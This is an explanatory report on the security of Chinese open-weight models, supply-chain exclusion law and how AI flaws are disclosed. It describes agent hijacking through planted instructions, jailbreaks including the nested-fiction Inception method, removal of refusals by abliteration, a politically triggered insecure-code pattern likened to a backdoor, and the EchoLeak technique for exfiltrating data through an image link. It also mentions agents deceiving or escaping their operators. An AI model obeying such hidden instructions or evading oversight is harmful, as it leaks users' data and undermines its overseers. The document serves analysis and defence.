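| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | Heavily censored in Chinese, much less so in English, Spanish and Arabic |
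| May 2026 | V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | About eight months behind the best US models |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Resisted every public hijacking attack, but helped to build cyber attacks |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Behind the best US models at cyber attacks, with safeguards that did not stop it attempting them |
| September 2026 | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | The most capable open-weight model for cyber attacks so far |

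For the first evaluation, CAISI compared the three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 sets of tests. One of its two security findings concerns agent hijacking, CAISI's name for indirect prompt injection against an agent. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on US frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their material. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. A buyer cannot work out from the ratio alone how often the attacks worked, since success rates of 12% against 1% and 60% against 5% would both produce it.

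CAISI also tested the models with a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that a model answers it despite being trained to refuse. R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. CAISI found four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives in answers from DeepSeek's models as in those from the US models.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains its methods in more detail. To measure hijacking, CAISI's staff put the model in charge of a simulated office and hid attacks in invented emails, calendar entries and documents. Each attack was meant to make the model do one of four malicious tasks. For each combination of task and hiding place, staff picked the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks in a practice round, then used it in the real test. None of the selected attacks ever hijacked GLM-5.2.

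CAISI then used an automated system to invent new attacks and adapt them to each model, though it tested only one task and one place to hide the attack. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models in the comparison but fewer than the closed American ones. This second test is closer to what the ministry would face, because an attacker who knows which open-weight model the assistant uses can download a copy and practise on it unnoticed for as long as necessary. Earlier work by NIST found that an American model could resist familiar attacks and still fail against new ones.

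CAISI wrote 30 questions about cyber attacks, each with a clearly stated harmful or unauthorised purpose, to test whether GLM-5.2 would comply with malicious requests. It asked them with and without the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them either way. But the model refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks step by step and did not state such a purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did.

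In these safeguard tests, the American models ran with their companies' extra filters, while the Chinese models had only the safeguards built into their weights. CAISI chose this setup because it matches how people would get each model, and it is fair for that purpose. Part of the difference in results would disappear if the ministry's vendor added its own filters to a downloaded model.

### Capability is a different worry

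The other 2026 evaluations mostly measure how well models can attack computer systems. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 reached an average of step 17 in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, compared with step 28.5 for the best US models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.3 followed in August. NIST estimated that it was about four months behind the leading US systems in cyber tasks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

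*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai.

These results matter to anyone a criminal might attack with GLM-5.3, including organisations that would never install it. They provide little information about the danger of buying it. The House committee's report mixes these two risks when it presents recent break-ins at South Korean banks as an early warning. According to the public reports it relies on, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A bank that had banned DeepSeek from its own computers would have been just as exposed. Taiwan's National Security Bureau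 similarly warned that five Chinese models could write attack scripts (The Hacker News, 2025), which concerns what users can do with the models.

There is also reason to read CAISI's comparisons with some care. In the announcement of the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted", and the centre's instructions come from a plan to keep America ahead. The Decoder says CAISI likely has a political agenda, noting that in May the centre found the gap between American and Chinese models widening while an independent index showed it fairly steady. That dispute is about capability, where results depend heavily on the choice of tests. On security, CAISI published a result for GLM-5.2 that was fairly flattering to a Chinese company, which is some evidence that it reports what it finds.

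### DeepSeek and the word "Tibet"

The most suggestive evidence of something worse than weak defences comes from CrowdStrike, a private American security company. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), its researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 to write programs and added irrelevant details to the model's standing instructions. A typical detail was that the code was for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan.

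They used 50 programming tasks and 121 versions of the extra wording, and sent every combination five times, for 30,250 requests. Another language model graded the security of each program from 1 to 5. As a check, a person graded 85 of the programs. Judged against those grades, the model identified the vulnerable programs with 91% accuracy.

Without added context in its instructions, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. When the instructions said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate of severe vulnerabilities rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, though the rise of 8.2 percentage points is 43% of the original rate.

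Each version of the wording produced 250 programs, so 27.2% is 68 flawed programs, compared with about 48 at the normal rate. With 121 versions, a gap that size could appear somewhere by chance, so the Tibet figure would be weak evidence on its own. It has some support, because CrowdStrike reports that mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong all led to significantly less secure code. CrowdStrike doesn't say whether the grading model's input included the political wording, which might have influenced the grades.

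R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always accepted such requests. R1 often planned the whole program in its written-out reasoning and then declined in one sentence. CrowdStrike ran a downloaded copy of the model without any outside filter, so the refusals must come from the weights.

CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code, although the behavior resembles a backdoor triggered by a political word. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause, but its preferred explanation involves Chinese rules that require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". If DeepSeek trained R1 to treat certain groups as bad, R1 may have learned to behave badly in general when their names come up, including when it writes code. Researchers call this kind of spillover emergent misalignment.

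### Weakly defended, biased or sabotaged

These results support three different claims, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others. People often cite all the results together as proof that Chinese models are unsafe.

A model is weakly defended if outsiders can easily make it misbehave. CAISI's tests are strong evidence that the DeepSeek models of 2025 are weakly defended, and much weaker evidence that GLM-5.2 is. The weakness need not be deliberate, since a company in a hurry may have spent little on training its model to resist manipulation, but it can still be dangerous. If the ministry's assistant ran on an easily hijacked model, the contractor who hid a line of white text in a bid would be more likely to succeed.

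A model is biased if its training has tilted its answers, in this case towards the views of the Chinese government. CAISI's count of party narratives and the refusals CrowdStrike recorded are both evidence of such bias, though the Kimi K2 Thinking result suggests that the amount of censorship can depend heavily on the language. Bias matters more to an intelligence analyst asking about Taiwan than to an engineer converting a file, unless it also affects the code the model writes, as CrowdStrike's figures suggest it may.

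None of these results shows sabotage, which would mean that somebody deliberately planted a harmful behaviour in the model. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report contains no test for backdoors, and CAISI did not report finding one in its DeepSeek announcement. To show sabotage, an investigator would need evidence of intent, such as training records, a witness from inside the company, or a trigger too specific and too useful to an attacker to be an accident. The pattern CrowdStrike found might be accidental, because it would be of little use to an attacker. The model damaged code for Tibet only eight times in a hundred, and its refusals to do work for Falun Gong made the bias easy to notice.

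The lack of proof is only mildly reassuring, because existing scanners would probably miss a subtle backdoor. The House Homeland Security Committee reasonably says that these models' behaviour can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. This is a reason for caution about models from any supplier the buyer does not trust.

### What changes when the model runs at home

A common reply to worries about Chinese AI is that buyers can run an open-weight model entirely on their own machines. This removes some risks. Questions and documents no longer go to the developer's servers, where its government could demand them, and the developer cannot quietly change the model or cut off the service. If the network has no outside connection, it is also much harder for a hijacked agent to send data out.

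A downloaded model still contains any flaws or backdoors in its weights. CrowdStrike tested a copy it ran itself, and CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on servers it rented, so both sets of findings apply to local use. A backdoor that made the assistant leave out documents about a certain shipyard would work on a computer with no network connection, because it would not need to send data to anyone.

eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* notes that an organisation running the model locally also takes on access controls, logging, monitoring and testing, which a company selling access would otherwise partly handle. Anyone who holds the weights can also remove the model's trained refusals. One method, abliteration, finds the internal activity associated with refusing and cancels it. CAISI therefore treats its jailbreaking figures as a lower bound on how easily someone could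 misuse the model. This matters less for a ministry with trustworthy staff, unless someone has already removed the refusals from the copy it downloads.

### The laws that let Washington exclude a supplier

The US government has two main laws for keeping a technology supplier out of its systems for security reasons. Under either law, it can designate the supplier a supply-chain risk, which is a formal finding that bars or restricts the supplier.

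The older law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, lets the Defense Department exclude suppliers from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence and for commanding forces. It defines supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it, in order to spy on it or disrupt it. Before the secretary can exclude a supplier, the department's heads of acquisition and information technology must jointly recommend it, based on a risk assessment by the department's intelligence office. The secretary must then find in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and must notify Congress. The department may withhold its reasons from the supplier, in which case the supplier cannot challenge the decision through the usual bid protest.

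The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 applies across the whole government and provides two ways to exclude a supplier. First, a council of agencies can recommend an order that bars a supplier from many agencies or removes its products from them, and the secretary of homeland security, the secretary of defense or the director of national intelligence can issue the order for the systems in their charge. Second, the head of a single agency can act alone, under 41 U.S.C. 4713, for that agency's purchases. The act defines risk by what "any person" might do, so the government need not identify an adversary.

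Before a single agency can take action, the act requires much the same evidence as the defence law: a joint recommendation that draws on a risk assessment, and written findings that the step is necessary and that no milder measure would be enough. The act gives the supplier more protection, however. The agency must normally warn the supplier and allow 30 days for a reply, though it can delay the warning in urgent cases, and the supplier can challenge the result in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

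Under both laws, an official has to show a risk, which can be based on a supplier's ownership, legal obligations or past conduct. No one has to find a flaw in the product. Scanning a model can establish so little that a law requiring a proven backdoor would almost never apply to AI. But under the looser standard, a court or the public may have trouble telling a real security finding from a pretext.

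Americans often confuse these laws with the Commerce Department's Entity List, which already includes Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). The list restricts exports to the companies on it, but does not in itself stop an American firm from downloading their models.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The best-known use of these laws against an AI developer was against an American company, Anthropic, which had supplied its model Claude to the Defense Department, including for classified work. In early 2026 the department wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets without human control. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 27 February that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. The department gave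 formal notice in early March under both laws, so on 9 March Anthropic challenged the designation in both a federal trial court in San Francisco and the appeals court in Washington.

The government argued in its court papers that it could no longer trust Anthropic, because a supplier that objected to some military uses might disable its model or change the model's behaviour before or during an operation. Anthropic replied in sworn statements that it could not do this, because it had no access to the copies of Claude inside the government's classified systems and could not alter them without the government's agreement. It claimed that the department was really punishing it for stating its position in public, in violation of the First Amendment.

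On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, blocked both Anthropic's designation under the defence law and the president's order. She called the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" and thought that a law about sabotage by adversaries probably did not cover a supplier that argued openly over a contract. The department remained free to stop buying Claude. On 8 April the appeals court considering the designation under the 2018 act declined to suspend that designation, but did not decide whether it was lawful. The judges weighed a financial loss to one company against interference in how the military obtains AI during an armed conflict, and found for the government at that stage.

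As of April 2026, one designation was blocked, but the other was in force and kept Anthropic out of Defense Department contracts. Both orders were preliminary, so later rulings could change this. The appeals court had set a hearing for 19 May.

The government's worry is reasonable for some purchases. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change it overnight, and a military that depends on the model has little recourse. But this risk depends on who controls the running copy, so a Chinese open-weight model on the Pentagon's own machines would be safer in this one respect than an American model on the vendor's servers. No one in the dispute claimed to have found a fault in Claude.

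### China's questions about the H20

China has made a similar argument against American suppliers. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in its H20 AI chip. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls. The US government had stopped sales of the chip in April and agreed to let them resume only weeks before the summons.

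The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for advanced chips to report their location. It also said that US experts, whom it did not name, had described Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely as mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor that would allow remote access or control. A few days later its head of security, David Reber, wrote that the chips also had no kill switches or spyware and should never have them, because hackers would eventually be able to use any hidden control too.

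The regulator published no technical evidence, and no outsider has confirmed the allegation. The known vulnerabilities in Nvidia's drivers and container software appear to be ordinary mistakes. The underlying concern was American law. A bill in Congress would have made location checks compulsory, and if Washington could compel Nvidia to build in one hidden function, it could perhaps compel it to build in others. Nvidia could not fully remove that concern by denying the allegation, just as a denial from DeepSeek would not satisfy the House committee. China was also trying to get its companies to buy Chinese chips, so the allegation was commercially useful whether or not officials believed it.

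### When origin is a good enough reason

The case for excluding suppliers by origin does not depend on a proven backdoor. Its proponents argue that buyers cannot fully inspect a model's weights, and that even an honest supplier could later receive a government order that it could neither refuse nor reveal. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and Chinese AI companies must explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities.

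Such pressure on a supplier can outweigh a good test result. Suppose a ministry thinks there is one chance in 100 that a supplier under this pressure has delivered a sabotaged model, and one in 10,000 for a supplier it trusts. If a scanner that catches half of all sabotaged models finds nothing, the first figure falls only to about one in 200. The suspect model is still about 50 times more likely to be sabotaged than an unscanned model from the trusted supplier. These starting figures are invented, and the result depends on them, but a weak test cannot do much to change a strong prior suspicion. If the ministry has another model that works nearly as well, it gives up little by refusing the suspect one.

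A supplier's nationality, however, has little bearing on most of the ways AI systems have failed. The LiteLLM malware came through a hijacked security scanner, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI. The Straits Times reports that by September Reuters had found at least 20 studies of deception or evasion by agents powered by Chinese models, but no evidence that such agents had escaped their operators' control, as agents at American companies had. A foreign state could also poison an American model's training data.

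Chinese models differ considerably in security. GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than the DeepSeek and Moonshot models that CAISI tested alongside it, and F5, a security vendor, found wide variation in how easily attackers could manipulate Chinese open-weight models. Political bias is not limited to Chinese models. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) discusses CrowdStrike's results alongside the slant of Grok, the model from Elon Musk's American company xAI.

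Bans can also serve purposes other than security. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation, a form of model extraction, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). If the accusation is true, the American companies whose models were copied have a serious grievance, but the copying doesn't make the resulting models dangerous to run. Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* described the trade restrictions that the US government was preparing in July as a way to protect investment in American AI. The Chinese government was meanwhile considering limits on exporting Chinese models, which could cut off foreign users even if their own governments took no action.

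An article in Just Security proposes replacing judgements about origin with one set of tests for every model, American or foreign, and predicts that no Chinese model would come close to passing. GLM-5.2's results make that prediction less certain for hijacking. The larger problem is that the article lists backdoors among the things testers can measure. Testers can measure resistance to known attacks, and a common standard for that would be fairer and more useful than judging a model by its origin. But they have no dependable test for a deliberately hidden flaw, so buyers have to judge the supplier on that risk.

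This suggests that exclusions should be narrow. The ministry's assistant handles secrets that a foreign intelligence service would work hard to get, so refusing a model from a country that spies on the ministry is sensible even without proof. A Chinese ministry would have the same reason to refuse an American model. A company sorting restaurant reviews has much less to fear from sabotage and should care more about whether the model resists hijacking. Both buyers need to know what their vendor's product was built from, because a rule against Chinese suppliers doesn't stop a Chinese model from being sold under an American name.

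## Studies of how AI flaws are reported, numbered and fixed

A ministry that trusts its supplier still depends on that supplier to learn about flaws and fix them. Outside researchers find many of these flaws, and companies can make it easy or hard to report them. Recent studies of reporting forms, the CVE list and AI companies' policies suggest that practice falls well short of what the security agencies recommend.

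### What the agencies recommend

CISA published the current standard, *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), in July with the NSA and Japanese, Dutch and British partners. The guide is for software makers and online services in general, so it covers AI companies, but it has no advice specific to AI.

A company should first publish a disclosure policy that tells researchers which systems they may test, what they must not do and where to send reports. The agencies want the scope to be as wide as possible, because attackers ignore such limits. Staff should acknowledge each report within a set time, such as two or three business days, then judge its severity, develop a fix and let the researcher check that it works. The company should then publish a CVE record that gives the root cause, even if its own employees found the vulnerability.

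The agencies oppose non-disclosure agreements that stop researchers from ever publishing. They also oppose silent fixes, in which a vendor removes a vulnerability in a new version without mentioning it in the release notes. Customers are slower to install such a version because they don't know they need it.

The policy should also offer safe harbour, a promise that the company authorises good-faith research and will not take legal action over it. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01*, which requires civilian federal agencies to publish disclosure policies, explains that without such assurances researchers may not report flaws for fear of legal reprisal. But safe harbour binds only the company that offers it. If a third party sues the researcher, the guide's sample wording commits the company only to making its authorisation known. The vendor of the ministry's document assistant could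 therefore authorise tests of its own software, but not of the cloud company's servers or the systems of the firm that turns scanned pages into text.

Some of the guide's advice fits AI models poorly. For example, it lists repeatedly accessing the system among the activities a policy may prohibit. This makes sense for a database, where one successful intrusion proves that the vulnerability exists, but a tester measuring how often a model misbehaves may have to send it the same prompt hundreds of times.

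### What AI companies accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, compared the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies. They took the companies from product lists by the market research firm Gartner, then looked for policies through search engines, on company websites and on bug-bounty platforms, which host programmes that pay for valid reports.

The researchers found no reporting channel for 96 companies (36%), not even an email address for security reports. About 40% of the companies ran a bug bounty, 16% had a policy but paid nothing, and most of the rest gave only a contact address. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Among companies that supply models, about half mentioned AI flaws and only 8% lacked a channel.

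Safe harbour was also uncommon. It appeared in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI but only 18% of the others, which together comes to roughly 54 companies, or a fifth of the sample.

The policies differed most in which AI flaws they covered. The table shows how many times they explicitly accepted or excluded some of the main kinds.

| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
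| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 |

These numbers are small, but the pattern is fairly clear. Companies accept reports showing that someone can reach data or steal a model, but they are less willing to accept reports of problems with what a model writes. Google explained in its policy that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. OpenAI said in its policy that flaws in model behaviour were unsuitable for a bounty because they "cannot be fixed directly", though it accepted such reports, unpaid, through another channel.

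The study measured companies' written policies, which may differ from what the companies do. The coding-tool company Cursor did not mention AI flaws in its policy, but it patched one that let an attacker use prompt injection to run code on a user's machine. Some companies also have private programmes that the researchers could not see. The data ends in August 2025, and policies had changed quickly over the previous two years, so the share of companies mentioning AI is probably higher now.

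Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 publicly reported incidents involving the companies. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of companies accepted reports about such problems. The incident database relies heavily on news reports, which are more likely to cover visible harms than hidden data theft. The mismatch is therefore weak evidence that companies have their security priorities wrong, but it shows that many people harmed by AI have no obvious place to report the harm.

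### Twelve places to send a report

A researcher who finds one open reporting channel may still need to use several others. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 12 prominent reporting systems. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI ran four of them, and the other eight belonged to coordinators such as CERT/CC and CISA or to AI incident databases. The researchers compared what each system accepted, the questions reporters were asked and what happened to reports after submission. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including AI developers, academic researchers and coordinating bodies.

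The comparison and interviews revealed five problems:

- Many AI researchers did not know that the channels existed or which one to use.
- The systems accepted different kinds of flaws and classified them in incompatible ways.
- The forms ranged from 7 fields to 53, but many did not ask for details that developers need, such as the exact model version and how the reporter reached it.
- Reports rarely travelled beyond the organisation that received them.
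- Only one system gave guidance on child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal to possess even as evidence of a flaw.

Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. Eight coordinated to some extent with other organisations, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers published reports or shared them with competitors whose models might have the same flaw. A researcher who reported a flaw to one developer could therefore leave all the others unaware of it.

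The team built a tool, also called FLARE-AI, to reduce this work. A reporter answers six required questions and any optional ones she chooses. The tool produces a report that other programs can read, and she can send it to several developers, coordinators and databases at once. The tool stores the report only if she sends it. Security researchers tried early versions on real flaws they had already found, and the team changed the form in response.

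These researchers had an interest in showing that existing forms were inadequate, since they were proposing a replacement. But others can easily check many of their findings, such as the number of fields. The tool's benefits are less certain, because Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs, and most of the experts they consulted were from North America and Europe. They also leave for future work flaws that pass from one model to others through fine-tuning. The ministry would most need these flaws covered, because its vendor built the assistant on someone else's model.

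### What reaches the CVE list

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a group of language-model agents, some of which checked the others' work, to sort about 128,000 public vulnerability (CVE) records from 2021 to 2025. About 1.57% of them, or roughly 2,000, concerned AI. Two-thirds of these described ordinary vulnerabilities in AI software, such as a bug in a library. The other third, about 670 records or 0.52% of all those sorted, involved attacks aimed at models, such as evasion or prompt injection. Records of these attacks had become more common since 2024.

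Even a low error rate in sorting could distort such a small share. If the agents had wrongly labelled one in 200 of the unrelated records as an attack on a model, they would have added about 630 false matches, nearly as many as the total they found. Many CVE records are also too short to show how an attack works, and Maugeri recommends adding the full security notices in future.

Black Kite's *The AI Factor* reports that Trend Micro counted more than 2,100 AI-related records for 2025 alone. That is more than Maugeri found for almost five years, presumably because Trend Micro used a broader definition. Neither count measures how many flaws in models never reached the list.

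The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), run by a non-profit group, collects many kinds of AI flaws and numbers each one. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) found only 40 vulnerabilities in it, all numbered in 2022 or 2023, plus ten reports of specific incidents. A security team that relied on AVID would miss most of what researchers have learned about attacking models since 2023.

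### Why flaws in models strain the system

Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that adapting existing disclosure processes to AI security is "doomed to fail". The group includes staff from IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Germany's federal cyber security agency, so they know the existing processes well. They start with the differences between a bug in a program and a weakness in a model.

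A software bug usually recurs when triggered in the same way, but a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a vendor may fail to reproduce a genuine flaw. Suppose a prompt makes the ministry's assistant reveal a restricted passage 2% of the time. If the vendor tries it 50 times, there is a 36% chance (0.98^50) that it never works. The vendor would need 149 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. Repairs are also hard to test, because 100 attempts without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 3%. At least five of the companies in the policy study excluded some AI flaws because they could not reproduce them reliably.

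One weakness can also affect many companies' models. A CVE record normally lists particular products and versions, but an attack that works on most language models has no obvious list of affected products. Bieringer and colleagues see little use in recording repeatedly that models are vulnerable to well-known attacks. They would record which of these attacks people actually use, and against what kind of system.

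Repairs are also harder. A developer can retrain a model on examples of the attack, but retraining changes many weights and may alter unrelated answers. It may also block the reported prompt but not a reworded version. If the flaw is in the open-weight model that the ministry's assistant is built on, the vendor has to obtain the corrected model, repeat its fine-tuning and test the whole assistant again. The correction does not change copies that other people have already downloaded.

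The severity of a flaw depends on where someone uses the model. Bieringer and colleagues point out that confusing red with green is much more dangerous in a self-driving car than in a supermarket checkout that recognises apples. A single severity score for the model would mislead the carmaker, the supermarket or both.

One proposal is for companies to collect harmful inputs and release them in batches, giving developers time to prepare defences and sharing the cost of training against them. Where a model is secret, a company could demonstrate the cause of a flaw on a public model instead. Both ideas are sensible, though batches would leave some developers uninformed until the next release, and a public model may not fail in the same way. The claim that adapting the existing process will fail seems too strong, because companies have already used it to deal with some flaws that depend on a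 model's behaviour.

### EchoLeak and Inception

The best-known example is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and documents. Researchers at the Israeli security company Aim Security found it and told Microsoft in January 2025. An attacker could exploit it just by emailing someone whose organisation used Copilot.

The email contained instructions worded as if they were for the human reader, which helped them get past Microsoft's filter for prompt injections. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot retrieved the email along with genuine company documents. The instructions told the model to put the most sensitive information available to it in the web address of an image. The employee's browser then tried to load the image, which sent the information out without the employee having to click on anything.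 Microsoft had defences against this too, but the researchers got past them by writing links in an unusual way and routing the request through one of Microsoft's own services.

Microsoft repaired its servers and in June 2025 published a record, CVE-2025-32711, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The company said that no customers had been affected and that they did not need to act. A faulty PDF library would be handled in much the same way. The process worked because the attack broke an ordinary security rule, that outsiders must not read a company's documents, and because Microsoft controlled every server that needed repair. The repair closed the route by which data escaped, but the underlying model still could not tell instructions from other text.

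In a jailbreak called Inception, a user asked a chatbot to imagine a fictional scenario, then a second scenario inside the first in which the safety rules did not apply. The same approach worked, with little change, on chatbots from companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek. CERT/CC coordinated the reports and published a note in April 2025. It numbered the note VU#667211 under its own system, but the jailbreak did not receive a CVE number.

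Several companies changed their services to block the Inception jailbreak, but a user could still look for another story with the same effect. Most of the policies that mention jailbreaks would exclude Inception because the user only got an answer that the company did not want to give, and no victim's data leaked. The distinction between a jailbreak and an attack with a victim becomes less clear once a model can act. If a contractor hid similar wording in a document to make a ministry's assistant ignore its restrictions, the jailbreak would be part of an attack on someone else.

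### Whether prompt injection can be fixed

The UK's NCSC addressed this question in December 2025 in a post titled *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a command into a box meant for data, such as a name, and the database carries it out. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own commands separately from the data, so the database never treats the data as a command.

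Language models do not separate instructions from data, so the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, might never be fully preventable. It advised designers to limit the damage by restricting what a model can do after reading untrusted text, and to consider not using a language model if the remaining risk is too great.

Training can still make attacks harder. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 resisted all the publicly known attacks that the centre selected, but newly invented attacks were more successful. A vendor can therefore honestly report that it has fixed a particular injection, but a claim to have fixed prompt injection in general would deserve much more suspicion.

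Some researchers have tried to put the missing barrier outside the model. Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published one such design, CaMeL, in 2025. One model writes a plan using only the user's request, a second model reads untrusted documents but cannot call any tools, and ordinary software checks where each piece of data may go. CaMeL completed 77% of a standard set of office tasks with a guarantee against certain attacks, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. The design could block an attack like EchoLeak, because the software could prevent company data from being sent to an unknown address. It would not stop a contractor's hidden text from causing the second model to leave a rival's bid out of a summary, since no data would go anywhere it shouldn't.

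The useful fix is therefore often in the system around the model. Vendors have something specific to change when a report identifies the tool, permission or link through which an injection causes harm. If the report shows only that the model followed a hidden instruction, the vendor may filter only that wording.

### Repairs that leave no public record

Microsoft could have fixed EchoLeak without publishing a CVE record, because the flaw was in a service that Microsoft runs itself. Customers who install software learn from CVE records that they need a new version, but a company can repair its own service without telling anyone. For years, many cloud companies did not assign CVE numbers when customers had nothing to install. Microsoft announced in June 2024 that it would start assigning them for critical vulnerabilities in its cloud services, and it published the EchoLeak record under that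 policy.

The July 2026 guide covers online services as well as installed software and tells providers of both to avoid silent fixes. But it is voluntary, and silent fixes are especially easy with a hosted model. The provider may change the model, the filters and the standing instructions several times without changing the product's name, so customers may not notice a repair.

The ministry would want a record of the flaw even if the repair required no work on its part. Suppose its assistant ran on a hosted service that had a flaw like EchoLeak from January to May. The ministry would need those dates to search its logs for suspicious requests and to judge whether a foreign intelligence service might have read its documents. If the provider didn't disclose the flaw, the ministry would have no reason to look, and it might have deleted the logs by the time it heard of the flaw elsewhere.

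The missing records also weaken the research. Maugeri could count only the flaws that companies published, so a company that discloses its flaws looks worse than a competitor that hides them. Before treating a short list of CVE records as a sign of a safe service, a buyer should check whether the company assigns CVE numbers to flaws in its cloud products.

### Extending the old process or building a new one

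CISA and CERT/CC have mostly favoured extending the existing vulnerability process to AI. CISA officials argued in 2023 that AI is software and that developers should manage its vulnerabilities as they do those of other software. Staff at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which includes CERT/CC, had already explored the idea in *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2021), a thought experiment about what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE numbers. They hoped, among other things, that this would connect the academics who discover such flaws with the people who run the affected systems. *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, a Stanford working paper, also recommends applying existing disclosure policies to AI.

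A 2024 paper by CERT/CC staff on lessons from their own AI cases found that the familiar steps of finding the right people, checking the report and agreeing on publication still applied, although many AI developers had not followed them before. Using the existing system for AI flaws has a practical advantage, since a ministry's security team already reads CVE records and knows whom to call. A separate system for AI would give the team another list to check. It might also force researchers to decide whether a flaw belonged to the model or the software before they could report it, even though some flaws, such as EchoLeak, involve both.

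The other camp thinks this approach leaves too much out. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, propose a process for flaws of every kind, including biased or unreliable behaviour that no attacker caused. Developers would state in more detail what a model is for, and an independent panel could settle disputes over whether it had failed. This would help when companies dismiss a report as expected behaviour, but the panel would need funding. Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli (2024), in *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software*, want a dedicated database linked to AI bills of materials, which could help the ministry discover that a flaw in a model affects a product built on it.

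Longpre and a larger group set out the fullest version in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper. They called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes with a broad scope and a centre to pass reports to every affected developer. They also wanted companies to extend safe harbour beyond hacking laws, protecting good-faith testers from losing access as well as from legal action. A tester who gets a chatbot to produce dangerous text through her own account may not have hacked anything, but she has probably broken the company's terms of use, and the company could end her research by closing her account.

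Companies can reasonably reply that a criminal may claim to be a tester, and that a promise never to close accounts would protect criminals as well as testers. The July guide's approach to ordinary hacking is a partial answer because it protects only people who make a good-faith effort to follow the published rules. A company could require testers to register, promptly report what they find and keep harmful output private. But registration would exclude people who need anonymity, and a company's safe harbour cannot make it legal to create or possess prohibited images.

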